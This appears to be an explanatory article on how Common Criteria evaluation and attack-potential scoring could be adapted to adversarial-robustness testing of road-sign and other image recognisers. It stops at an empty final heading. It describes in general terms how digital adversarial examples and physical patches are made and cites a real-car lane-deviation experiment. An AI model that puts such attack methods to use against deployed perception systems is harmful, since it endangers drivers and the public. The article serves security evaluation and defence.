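# Adapting IT Security Evaluation Schemes to Machine-Learning Robustness Testing

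## Security evaluation and attacks on machine perception

In an IT security evaluation, an independent laboratory examines and attacks a product, then reports whether it meets predefined security requirements. The main international standard for these evaluations is Common Criteria (CC), which ISO and IEC also publish as ISO/IEC 15408. Government agencies from twelve countries contributed to it, and it is typically used to evaluate smart cards, operating systems and network devices.

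Machine perception software turns camera images or other sensor data into labels such as "stop sign", "pedestrian" or "registered user". Today it is usually a deep neural network, a model that learns its task from examples. An attacker can alter what the camera captures so that a model that classifies ordinary images well gets the altered one wrong. Older security evaluation schemes had no ready test for this weakness, and standards bodies and laboratories are now adapting them to cover it. Machine-learning researchers measure resistance to such attacks in their own way, as a percentage called robust accuracy. When a buyer is told that a product "withstands attack", the claim may rest on either approach, and the two give an outsider different things to check.

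An attacker might stick a printed patch on a stop sign so that a car's road-sign recogniser, which uses a front camera, mistakes it for a speed limit sign.

### Roles and documents in a Common Criteria evaluation

Common Criteria's companion volume on method, *CEM:2022* (2022), defines four roles in an evaluation. The sponsor commissions the work and is responsible for getting evidence to the evaluator. The developer makes the product and supplies most of that evidence, such as design documents, test results and sometimes source code. The evaluator examines and attacks the product. An evaluation authority runs the scheme, monitors the evaluator and issues the certificate, although in the European scheme a certification body reviews the evaluator's work and issues the certificate. One company may be both sponsor and developer, but separate organisations must hold the other roles so that nobody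 with a stake in the result can influence it.

The evaluator needs to know exactly what is under examination. Part 1 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), calls this the target of evaluation, which is a set of software, firmware or hardware, possibly with its user guidance. It may be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. For the road-sign recogniser, the developer could draw the boundary around the neural network alone, or around the network, the camera and the software that crops and rescales each picture. Everything outside the boundary is the operational environment, and the evaluator does not check whether it behaves as it should. Nobody may present the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole product.

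Two documents state what the target has to withstand. A protection profile covers a type of product, such as "road-sign recognisers for passenger cars", regardless of how any one manufacturer builds it. User groups or technical working groups can write one, and many products can share it. The developer typically writes the security target, which covers a single product. It names the assets to protect, the threats to them and the assumptions about the operating environment, and derives security requirements from these in a standardised vocabulary. If the standard's catalogue has no suitable requirement, the author may write a new one in the same form. Buyers can compare two manufacturers' products on common terms if both claim conformance to the same protection profile.

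Suppose the developer of the road-sign recogniser assumes in the security target that road authorities keep signs free of stickers. Preventing the patch attack is then left to the operating environment, so the evaluator has no reason to try it, and the recogniser can pass without anyone breaking the rules. Before relying on a result, risk owners (the standard's term for buyers and others who bear the consequences) therefore have to check that the security problem in the target matches their own, that their surroundings meet the stated assumptions, and that they install and run the product as the guidance prescribes.

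Once the security target has passed evaluation, the evaluator works through a long list of small tasks and assigns verdicts. Every verdict starts as "inconclusive" and becomes a pass or a fail. The overall verdict is a pass only if every individual verdict is a pass. The evaluator then writes a technical report for the certification body, which decides on the certificate. A certificate therefore means only that a particular version of the target met the specified requirements to the specified level of assurance.

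It is debatable whether misread road signs belong in an IT security evaluation scheme. The Common Criteria address the protection of assets against disclosure, modification and loss of use. The standard may be used in other areas, but it "makes no claim of applicability" there. If a sticker causes a car to misread a sign as a speed limit, the effect resembles a loss of integrity, though no data inside the car has changed.

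### Current editions and the EU scheme

In May 2026, ISO and IEC published the fifth edition of ISO/IEC 15408-1, which contains the general model, to replace the 2022 edition. The main changes listed in ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) are modest. They include updated terminology, clearer rules for some conformance claims and for modular profiles, and corrections. The roles and documents described above still apply. The evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045, also has a 2026 edition. The record for CEN's European version, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), gives a publication date of 26 May 2026.

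The 2022 revision was the larger change. It added a framework that technical communities can use to derive their own test procedures for a given technology, and this is the most obvious place for machine perception to enter the standard. A technical report on the revision, ISO/IEC (2022), distinguishes attack-based from specification-based evaluation. Roughly, in an attack-based evaluation the laboratory searches for a successful attack and judges the effort it took, while in a specification-based one it carries out prescribed tests.

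The participating governments issued the 2022 text as CC:2022, and older versions are still being phased out. The laboratory atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) gave the timetable as of July 2024. Schemes would stop accepting most new evaluations under the previous version, CC 3.1, after June 2024. They would accept those with "exact conformance" (where the security target may contain only requirements from the protection profile) until the end of December 2026. New evaluations under CC:2022 could rely on old protection profiles until the end of 2027. Corrections also continue, and Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) runs to 263 pages. A security target must state which edition it follows, so readers of a certificate can check there.

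The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. Manufacturers cannot assess their own products under EUCC. An accredited testing laboratory and an accredited certification body, independent of each other, must assess them. The scheme uses the standard's vulnerability analysis requirements, AVA_VAN, which have five levels of rising attacker strength. A certificate should last no more than five years. Protection profiles can also be certified, but only by a public body or by a certification body with prior approval for that profile, because later products are evaluated against them.

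The EU normally requires an evaluation method specific to the type of product for AVA_VAN levels 4 and 5. Two product groups have an established method: smart cards and similar devices, and hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals. The lists accompanying the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), an amendment of December 2025, contain profiles for passport chips, signature devices, tachographs and payment terminals, but none for image recognition. At that time, the maker of a road-sign recogniser would have needed exceptional approval for a certificate at either level, including approval of the method. The amendment also requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to publish the security target behind every EUCC certificate in English. Outsiders can therefore read what a certificate covers, including any assumption about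 clean road signs.

### Attacks on a road-sign recogniser

A recogniser of this kind computes a score for each label and reports the label with the highest score. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can calculate whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the score for "stop" and raise the score for "speed limit". The attacker makes these small changes to all the pixels, recalculates, and repeats until the label changes. The altered image is an adversarial example, an input changed to make a model misclassify it. To a person, it may look the same as the original.

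That procedure is a digital attack, which changes only the image data. To use it against the car, the attacker would have to alter the data between the camera and the network, and someone with that much access to the car's electronics may have simpler ways of doing harm. A physical attack changes the world in front of the camera, and its best-known form is the adversarial patch. The attacker cannot control the distance, angle or light, so they optimise the pattern over many simulated or photographed views, then print it and stick it on the sign. The patch can be garish as long as passers-by take it for a sticker.

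*ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* is a proposal for a new international standard on attacks against image recognition, posted for comment by the British Standards Institution (BSI, not to be confused with the German federal security office of the same initials). Its recurring example is a patch that causes a stop sign to be recognized as a speed limit sign. The proposal distinguishes digital perturbations from physical attacks demonstrated with tangible objects. A successful digital attack is weak evidence that the attack would work on the road, because a perturbation of a few brightness steps may not survive printing, glare or a dirty lens.

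Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the model, including its architecture, parameters, training data and any defences. In a black-box attack, they see only the outputs, but they can query the recogniser thousands of times to see how its answers change, or train a similar model, build a patch against it, and try the patch on the real car. If the developer has added a defence, such as a filter that looks for patches, a fair test includes an adaptive attack designed against that defence, because a patch made to evade the filter may get past it even if off-the-shelf patches don't.

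A laboratory evaluating a product under Common Criteria often has the design documents, so it can attack with more knowledge than a vandal would have. The attack potential, a point score for the effort an attack needs, takes into account how hard it would be for a real attacker to obtain that knowledge.

### Robust accuracy in one example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 photographs of road signs, and the recogniser reads 960 of them correctly. Its ordinary accuracy is 96%. The tester now allows an attacker to change the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and runs one stated white-box attack on every photograph. Afterwards the recogniser still reads 610 correctly. The limit of 8 steps is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The robust accuracy under that attack and that budget is 610 out of 1,000, or 61%. In symbols:

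robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of photographs i for which f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here n is the number of photographs, xᵢ a photograph, yᵢ its true label, f the recogniser, δᵢ the attacker's change to xᵢ and ε the budget. The failures include 40 photographs that the recogniser misread before the attack, so the attack itself caused 350.

In a patch attack, the budget limits the area the attacker may change. The attacker may use any colours, but only on, say, 5% of the sign's surface. If the recogniser then reads 430 photographs correctly, its robust accuracy against that patch attack is 43%. Neither this figure nor the 61% can be derived from the other, because the two budgets permit different changes. Both figures also depend on the quality of the attack, since a better attack with the same budget might make the recogniser misread more photographs.

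### Four questions for a robustness claim

A verifiable claim is a statement about a system that a second competent party could check and would judge the same way. Verifying a claim that a recogniser resists attack means asking whether the pass mark was set before the test, whether a second laboratory would reach the same verdict, which attacks the claim covers, and whether it still holds once attacks improve.

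Robust accuracy on its own has no pass mark. A developer who measures 61% and then announces that anything above 60% counts as robust has chosen the pass mark to fit the result. Under Common Criteria, the security target states the requirements, and every verdict is a pass or a fail. Part 4 of Common Criteria (2022) also lets the designers of a test procedure include pass/fail criteria in it. For the stop sign, they would have to settle details that are easy to leave vague, such as whether an attack succeeds if the car misreads a patched sign in three video frames and reads it correctly in the next thirty.

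Agreement between laboratories is harder to achieve. Common Criteria aims for objective and repeatable results, but a note in it acknowledges that following the state of the art often has to be traded against repeatability, and many of the criteria call for expert judgement. Evaluators must record their work in enough detail for someone to reconstruct it, and certification bodies look for consistency across laboratories. Two teams trying to design the best patch they can may well still produce different patches, whereas they should get nearly the same percentage if they run the same attack code on the same 1,000 photographs. That repeatability is an advantage of the metric, but it shows only that both teams measured the same thing.

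The Common Criteria distinguish exploitable vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use in the product's actual surroundings, from residual ones, which only an attacker stronger than anticipated could use. A product can pass with residual vulnerabilities, so its certificate means that it resists attackers up to a certain strength. The reader has to look up that strength and the list of threats. The 61% figure is also limited, because it covers only one attack, one budget and digital changes. It does not measure robustness to physical changes such as stickers on stop signs.

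Attacks on perception also improve quickly. BSI's proposal counts about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, against 57 with "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Counting titles is a crude measure, and many of those papers concern speech or other inputs, but a laboratory's list of known attacks will clearly go out of date quickly. This is normal under the Common Criteria, where a certification result may cease to be valid when someone finds a new vulnerability in the product. The developer can then repair the product or rewrite the security target to exclude the vulnerability, which would make the claim true but less useful to the car's owner.

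After certification, EUCC requires the certificate holder to analyse potential vulnerabilities that come to light and report those that prove exploitable. If the threats change while the product stays the same, the 2025 amendment provides for a reassessment, after which the certification body confirms, extends or withdraws the certificate. A change to the product that may weaken the assurance calls for a new evaluation. Retraining the road-sign recogniser on new photographs would probably count as such a change, since it alters the parameters the evaluator attacked, and a developer who retrains every few months would then need repeated evaluations. With a published robust accuracy, by contrast, no one has to update the 61% by repeating the test with newer attacks.

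## How Common Criteria scores the effort an attack takes

A Common Criteria evaluator calculates the attack potential of a successful attack by adding up points for effort in five categories. The evaluator then compares the total with the strength of attacker the product must resist. A high total favours the developer because it means the attack was hard.

The calculation is in an annex to ISO/IEC 18045, and the numbers below come from the final draft of the 2022 edition. The annex is guidance, so an evaluation authority can instruct its laboratories to use another method, as European authorities have done for smart cards.

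### The five factors

Elapsed time covers everything from the search for a weakness to the successful attack. For the patch on the stop sign, it would include the weeks an attacker spends optimising the pattern as well as the minute it takes to stick it on.

Expertise means general skill. A layman has no particular expertise, a proficient person knows how products of this type behave, and an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. The evaluator may choose "multiple experts" only when different steps of the attack need experts in clearly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

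Knowledge of the target is information about this particular product. It can be public, restricted (shared with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement), sensitive (confined to certain teams at the developer) or critical (known to a few individuals). If the developer of the road-sign recogniser confines the network's parameters to one team, an attack that needs them scores 7 points for this factor. If the developer has merely altered a publicly available design, the evaluator picks a value between 0 and 3.

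Window of opportunity describes the access an attacker needs. Easy access means less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product. Moderate access means less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and anything beyond either limit is difficult. If an attack needs two weeks but the product changes its key every week, there is no window, and the evaluator treats the attack as infeasible regardless of its points on other factors.

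Equipment is standard if anyone can readily get it, for instance by downloading a simple attack script. Specialised equipment, such as a power analysis tool or a few hundred networked PCs, takes some effort to acquire. Bespoke equipment is very expensive, custom-made or subject to controlled distribution.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to one day 0; one week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; up to two, three, four, five and six months 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 respectively; longer 19 |
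| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: not exploitable |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The attack potential is the sum of the five values, so it ranges from 0 to 57. The evaluator may choose a value between two levels when a case falls near the boundary. For example, an attack that needs twenty copies of the product can get a window score between 1 and 4.

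The factors partly substitute for one another. An expert may do in a week what a proficient person does in three months, and better equipment can also save time. The evaluator has to consider the routes to the same result and score the one that takes the least effort, since a real attacker would choose it.

The table has no row for motivation, although ISO/IEC describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. Motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack, and the value of an asset is subjective. Whoever writes the security target or protection profile considers motivation earlier, when deciding what kind of attacker the product should face.

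### From points to a verdict

The evaluator first lists attack scenarios and scores them on paper, then runs penetration tests where needed to find out which ones work. Only successful attacks count towards the verdict, and the evaluator looks up the score of each one in a second table.

| Score of a successful attack | Attack potential it requires | AVA_VAN levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
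| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1, 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 |

AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2 require a product to resist attackers with Basic attack potential. Level 3 raises this to Enhanced-Basic, level 4 to Moderate and level 5 to High. If the security target claims level 5 and an attack rated at 21 points succeeds, the product fails, because an attacker with High potential could carry it out. The same attack would not stop the product from passing at level 4. A product fails if even one attack below the threshold for its claimed level succeeds, however many others it has withstood.

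No single factor reaches 20 points. If a layman can break a product with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access, the attack scores at most 19, even if it takes years, so the product cannot pass at level 4 or 5.

The levels also differ in how thoroughly the evaluator looks for weaknesses. At level 1 the evaluator searches public sources, and at level 2 adds an unstructured analysis of the developer's evidence. At level 3 the evaluator looks more closely at parts that raised concern earlier in the evaluation. At levels 4 and 5 the evaluator examines all the design evidence methodically, following a plan. ISO/IEC expects evaluators to know the attacks in conference papers and university theses only from level 3 upwards. This matters for a road-sign recogniser because academic researchers have published much of the work on adversarial examples. An evaluator at level 2 could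 follow the method correctly and still miss a recent attack.

Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro explain in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* that an EUCC certificate at assurance level "substantial" covers AVA_VAN 1 or 2, and one at level "high" covers 3, 4 or 5. A buyer therefore needs to look up the AVA_VAN level to learn whether a product certified as "high" had to withstand attacks of up to 13 points or up to 24.

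The bands also determine which vulnerabilities count as residual. At level 4, for example, residual vulnerabilities are those that take at least High attack potential to exploit. FMV, the Swedish defence agency whose certification body runs the national scheme, asks evaluators to report only the residual vulnerabilities in the band just above the one they tested. An evaluation at level 2 would list those that need Enhanced-Basic potential and could leave out any that need more.

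The score also doesn't measure an attack's consequences, since the method treats the damage from every successful attack as the maximum, as Malacario and colleagues point out. The method also rates attacks one at a time, although exploiting one vulnerability can make another easier to exploit. ISO/IEC warns that several weaknesses with high individual scores may together justify a lower rating, but gives no formula for combining them.

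### Guessing a pass number

ISO/IEC illustrates the calculation with a terminal that asks for a pass number. Users choose a number of four to six digits, all different, and may not pick a run such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. Nobody guards the terminals. After a sixth wrong entry the terminal locks for an hour, but the count of failures resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five attempts every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock.

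The evaluator assumes that the user picked only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 sequences of four different digits, and excluding the seven rising runs and seven falling runs leaves 5,026. The attacker needs 2,513 attempts on average, which takes about 42 hours at 60 attempts an hour.

The attack takes up to a week, which scores 1 point. The other four factors score 0 because the attacker can be a layman, needs no inside knowledge or special equipment, and has free access to the terminals. The total is 1, so the product fails at every AVA_VAN level.

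The published example has two inconsistencies, neither of which changes the conclusion here. It describes the access as "easy", which would add a point under the table, and the result as too low to count as Basic, although the Basic band starts at 0.

Suppose the developer responds by requiring six digits. There are then 151,190 permitted numbers, and the average attack takes 75,595 attempts, or about 52 days, which is worth 7 points for time. The result then depends on whether the evaluator thinks someone would notice the attack. If nobody watches the terminals, access is still unlimited and the total stays at 7, so the product still fails. If the evaluator decides that someone would notice a stranger typing numbers for seven weeks, access becomes difficult, which adds 10 points. The total of 17 falls in the Moderate band, and the product could pass at level 3.

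Publicly available tools can have an equally large effect. An evaluator guide from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), based on an older version of the Common Criteria, compares two attacks. In the first, an expert adapts an attack tool from the internet and succeeds within two weeks. The attack scores 2 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for specialised equipment, 12 in total, so the product can meet levels 1 and 2. In the second, a proficient person succeeds within a day using a ready-made tool from the internet. The attack scores 3 for expertise and nothing else, so the product fails at every level. The tool may be just as sophisticated in both cases, but in the second somebody has already adapted it to this kind of product and published the result.

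The guide therefore tells evaluators to check what is available at the time of each evaluation rather than rely on an earlier rating of a similar product. A patch generator for road-sign recognisers would lower the score in the same way once someone put a ready-to-use version online.

### The smart-card version

Smart-card evaluators found the generic table too coarse, so chip makers, card vendors, laboratories and certification bodies developed a more detailed version through the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL), a collection of shared guidance for European evaluations. The current version for EUCC is ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (February 2025). The group of national authorities that advises on EU certification endorsed it in March 2025. When ENISA published it, the European Commission had not yet made it binding.

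The main change is to score finding an attack (identification) separately from repeating it on another copy of the product (exploitation). JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* notes that the general method has not made this distinction since version 3.1 of the Common Criteria. Card issuers still need it. If one team spends months finding a way into a bank card and then publishes the script, the bank needs to know how much work remains for the next criminal.

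In the identification phase, the attacker works out the attack and demonstrates it on the product. ENISA assumes that this produces a step-by-step script, which a different attacker then follows on another card. The script may specify where to aim a laser and when to fire it, so the second attacker needs less time and often less skill. The evaluator scores both phases and adds the results.

| Factor | Levels, with points for finding / repeating |
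|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 (in justified exceptions) |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; a further level, "critical+", 9 for finding, with repeating rated not practical |
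| Access | fewer than 10 samples 0/0; fewer than 30: 1/2; fewer than 100: 2/4; more than 100: 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Special test samples | public or not required 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (finding only) |

The same amount of time adds more points in the repeating phase than in the finding phase, because an attack that takes three weeks every time is a smaller threat to a card issuer than one that takes three weeks once and an hour thereafter. If the attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, repeating the attack scores no points, because the script already contains the key. Repeating an attack with a patch that works on every car with the same recogniser would score almost as low, as later attackers would only have to print the patch.

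The last row concerns samples that the developer prepares for the laboratory, for instance with some protections switched off or with a secret key that the evaluator knows. They save the laboratory a lot of time, but an ordinary attacker may not be able to get them. The evaluator therefore calculates the score twice, once for the attack as the laboratory performed it and once for an attacker without such samples, and usually takes the lower total. ENISA makes an exception if the attack is impractical without the samples, the samples are not publicly available, and the developer formally states that users cannot reach the special function on devices in the field. The evaluator must then discard the score obtained with the samples and rate the attack as not practical.

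The score bands also differ. A successful attack must score at least 16 for the product to count as resistant to Basic attackers, 21 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 for Moderate and 31 for High. In the generic table the minimums are 10, 14, 20 and 25. A score of 22 therefore meets the Enhanced-Basic minimum here but the Moderate minimum in the generic table, so readers need to know which table produced a score.

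ENISA illustrates the method by rating a laser attack on three invented products, which use the same chip and differ only in their packaging. The attacker fires a laser at the chip to make it skip a check such as authentication.

| Packaging | Finding | Repeating | Total | Resistant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chip, or a package that is easy to etch away | 8 | 10 | 18 | Basic |
| Chip enclosed between two boards and resin, under another package | 9 | 12 | 21 | Enhanced-Basic |
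| Chip glued to a second chip that it needs in order to work | 10 | 14 | 24 | Enhanced-Basic |

Finding the attack on the bare chip takes less than a month (3 points) and requires a proficient attacker (2) and a specialised laser setup (3). Repeating it takes less than a week (4) and requires the same skill (2) and equipment (4). The harder packages add points only for access, because the attacker may destroy several chips while opening them. The glued chips score one point below Moderate, so a developer who wanted to reach AVA_VAN.4 would need a slightly stronger defence.

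The bare chip scores 11 points on the generic table (4 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment) if the whole attack fits within a month and access is unlimited. That score also satisfies levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. If the whole attack took five weeks, the generic score would rise to 14 and the chip would pass at level 3, while the smart-card score would stay at 18.

### Why a technology needs its own table

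ISO/IEC concedes that its values are "not mathematically proven" and that a technology or environment may need different ones. Generic evaluators consider how long an attacker can access a product unnoticed. This hardly applies to a bank card, which an attacker can buy or steal and take home, so smart-card evaluators instead count how many cards the attacker uses up.

They also limit how many cards an attack can realistically use. For a product with 20,000 units, an attack is "not practical" if finding it uses up 1,025 cards or repeating it uses up 248. Both limits depend on the number of units produced, up to a maximum of 2,000 cards for finding an attack and 500 for repeating it.

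Equipment is easier to judge when evaluators agree on price thresholds. ENISA suggests treating tools that cost up to €10,000 as standard, those up to €200,000 as specialised and anything above that as bespoke. Its accompanying list classes a high-end graphics card as standard and a high-end laser workstation as specialised. These categories would need checking before anyone applied them elsewhere, because an attacker who trains a patch may need several graphics cards for weeks, or may rent them for a day.

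Hardware devices with security boxes are another exception. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers products such as hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys, and tachographs, which record the driving times of lorry drivers. One of its annexes deals with the tachograph's printer drawer, a possible way into the device that a bank card doesn't have.

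None of these tables fully covers attacks on machine perception. An attacker can put an adversarial patch on a public sign without ever touching the car, and black-box attacks can need anywhere from almost no queries to thousands. Points for destroyed samples or opened packages measure little of the effort in such attacks, so the table proposed for deep learning has to define new levels.

### Are the points arbitrary?

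No experiment established that an expert is worth 6 points and a month 4, or that the two can be added. Small differences in judgement can change a verdict. In IPA's example of the modified tool, the attack scored 12 and the product passed at levels 1 and 2. If the evaluator had called the attacker proficient instead of expert, the total would have been 9 and the product would have failed at every level. Malacario and colleagues at Italy's national cybersecurity agency repeat an earlier criticism that the methodology is "too generic, abstract and subjective".

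They propose deriving the attack potential automatically from scores in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which analysts already assign to publicly catalogued software flaws. They count about 300,000 records in the main catalogue, so this could save a lot of work, especially when a certified product needs reassessment. It would help less with an attack that a laboratory has just invented, which would not yet have a CVSS score.

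The smart-card community relies on shared examples, so a laboratory that has to rate a new laser attack can compare it with attacks that others have already rated. ENISA publishes general descriptions of the main attack types and says that certification bodies can supply more detail and reference ratings. If laboratories score the reference attacks alike, it matters less that giving 6 points for an expert is a convention.

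Evaluators must justify each value in their technical report, and the developer can challenge it before certification. If the developer, laboratory and certification body cannot agree, the certification body decides. The laboratory must rate the effort an attack would take an outsider, even if it has perfected the procedure over years of similar evaluations. The effort of inventing a new attack counts towards the score only until a date that the certification body sets and the European scheme harmonises. After that, every laboratory must treat the technique as known.

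This is a good answer to the objection that two laboratories would pick different numbers, provided the examples do bring their ratings together. ENISA describes the procedure but doesn't report how closely laboratories agree, which would have to be measured. The answer is less useful to outsiders, because the certification bodies hold the detailed reference ratings and the three published examples concern invented products. Agreement also doesn't show that the scores are right. Every laboratory might rate an attack at 31 points while a criminal group finds it easy, and nobody would discover the error until the attack happened.

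A new technology has no previously rated attacks to compare against. The first laboratories to evaluate road-sign recognisers could use the same scoring table and still disagree about whether an adversarial patch requires an expert or a proficient attacker. They would need to agree on ratings for a few real patches before their scores were comparable.

### Vehicle cybersecurity engineering

Car manufacturers already use the same kind of score for risk assessment. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, calls for engineers to analyse how attackers could harm a vehicle's systems and how feasible each route would be. It recognises three ways to rate feasibility: attack potential, part of the CVSS score, or a simpler rating based on how close the attacker has to get, from remote access over a network to physical contact.

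The attack-potential option uses the five factors from ISO/IEC 18045: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the system or component, window of opportunity and equipment. Engineers add up the points and convert the total into a feasibility rating from "very low" to "high". An attack that needs High attack potential in Common Criteria terms is difficult, so its feasibility is low. Engineering tools also support the method. For example, the ISO 21434 project template from the software vendor No Magic includes an "Attack Potential Based Attack Path" element.

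The manufacturer then combines feasibility with impact, meaning the damage to safety, finances, the vehicle's operation or privacy. It uses the resulting risk value to decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Common Criteria has no equivalent step. The impact of the patched stop sign depends on what the car does with the reading. A recogniser that only displays the speed limit on the dashboard creates much less danger than one that controls the accelerator, although the attack is equally easy in both cases.

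UN Regulation No. 155 makes this work a legal requirement in the countries that apply it, including EU member states, where it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, assess and treat risks over a vehicle's life. For each vehicle type, it must then identify the critical elements, assess the risks exhaustively, put protections in place and test that they work. An annex lists threats and countermeasures to consider. Once the vehicle is on sale, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

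The regulation does not prescribe a scoring method or a minimum number of points. Manufacturers commonly follow ISO/SAE 21434 to show compliance, and may choose any of the three approaches to rating feasibility. The manufacturer therefore gives an attack its first score, whereas under Common Criteria an accredited laboratory does so after trying the attack. An approval authority or its technical service checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated high. If the manufacturer's engineers decide that a patch attack would take a team of experts several months, the risk rating falls, and outside testers are less likely to try the attack on a real sign.

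## A scoring table for attacks on image recognition

Smart-card evaluators wrote their own attack-potential table because the generic one suited their products badly. ISO and IEC are now drafting an equivalent for image recognition, ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology". Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. The table is meant for face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, though others may use it in different fields.

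### Origin and stage of the project

The project grew out of talks at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), where laboratories, certification bodies and manufacturers meet. Naruki Kai of Japan's IPA spoke on "Evaluation of AI-Based Technology" at the 2024 ICCC in Doha. The standards project began on 18 September 2025, and a month later Kai again spoke on AI and assurance at the 2025 ICCC in Songdo, South Korea.

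Eight national standards bodies supported the project, and eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States lead it, according to *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (ICCC, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 1 October 2026 in Rome. The ICCC (2026) programme lists Kai as project editor.

In June 2026 the German standards institute DIN still listed ISO/IEC's text as a working draft, an early stage at which much can change. According to the October abstract, the team was still writing realistic attack scenarios. The editors may later start separate projects to validate their scores on a model product.

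The abstract also covers large language models and AI agents. Attacks on chatbots usually consist of text, so camera angles and printed objects are irrelevant to them. If the editors include such systems, they will probably need separate levels for them.

### Complaints about the generic table

The proposal that BSI posted makes two complaints about the table in ISO/IEC 18045. One is that it has to cover every kind of IT product and so contains nothing about deep learning. An evaluator who reads that an attack took 10,000 queries and 700 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) will find no row for either quantity. Each laboratory would have to adapt the table or write its own guidance, and the results would probably differ between laboratories.

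The other complaint is that the table has four attacker strengths, while the EU's Cybersecurity Act has three assurance levels: basic, substantial and high. This is less serious, because EUCC already assigns each AVA_VAN level to "substantial" or "high". However, it assigns none to "basic", the level that someone writing rules for a cheap consumer camera might want. The drafters promise guidance on matching the four strengths to existing regulations.

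The proposal would keep the five factors but refine them with terms that deep-learning papers already use: white-box or black-box access, GPU time, the minimum number of queries, and imperceptibility. It gives no point values and doesn't assign each term to a factor, and some terms fit the factors more easily than others.

White-box or black-box access belongs in the row for knowledge of the target, but using only those two labels would make the row less precise than it is now. A developer may take the network's architecture from a published paper, keep the training data within one team and let only a few individuals see the weights (the network's learned parameters). An attack that needs only the architecture is much easier to prepare than one that needs all three, but researchers might call both white-box.

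GPU time overlaps with two existing factors, elapsed time and equipment. Suppose that optimising a patch takes 720 GPU hours. One graphics card would take a month, which scores 4 points for elapsed time. Thirty rented cards could finish in a day if the work can be split evenly, which scores nothing for time but may score 4 points for specialised equipment. An evaluator could instead count thirty rented cards as standard equipment because they are easy to rent, and the attack would then score nothing on either factor. A single scale in GPU hours would remove the need for that judgement.

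The number of queries matters only relative to how fast the attacker can make them. Ten thousand queries to an online service take under three hours at one per second. If each query requires holding a new printout in front of a car's camera and takes a minute, the same number takes about a week without a break. An online service can also block an account that sends too many pictures, while a car's manufacturer has no comparable way to stop an owner who tests patches in a garage.

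Imperceptibility is the hardest factor to score because there are reasons to give more points to both invisible and visible attacks. An invisible change may take more skill to produce, but a visible patch is harder to use if someone is likely to notice and remove it. The right score depends on where the product operates. A guard at a passport gate would stop a traveller with a garish pattern on his forehead, but a sticker on a stop sign might stay up for months.

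### Matching attacks to risk

The drafters also describe which attacks a laboratory should focus on, depending on the risk to the product's users. This is partly so that evaluators can set aside research papers on attacks that are too demanding for the level in question.

When the risk is low, as in personal applications without a security function, the laboratory should consider black-box attacks by someone with little or no knowledge of the product. It should exclude attacks that involve training a model to generate adversarial examples or patches, because the attacker assumed at this risk level knows little about deep learning.

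The example of significant risk is an automated cashier that recognises drinks and other goods by sight. A customer could stick a patch on an expensive item so that the till reads it as a cheaper one. For this system, the laboratory should concentrate on physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated with real objects and spend little time on digital ones.

Autonomous driving is the high-risk example. The laboratory should assume a white-box attacker and look for attacks that have broken the same or a similar defence. It should also try to make promising digital attacks work on the road, allowing for changes in camera view, lighting and the position of the pattern.

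*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) describes an experiment with a real car that supports this last requirement. Tencent's security laboratory placed three small circles on a road, and a Tesla's Autopilot steered into the opposing lane.

The proposal is also useful outside the laboratory. If researchers stated the value of each factor in their papers, readers could see how much effort an attack took as well as how often it succeeded. An evaluator could then rate a published patch without reconstructing the effort from the description of the experiment.

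### Scoring the stop-sign patch

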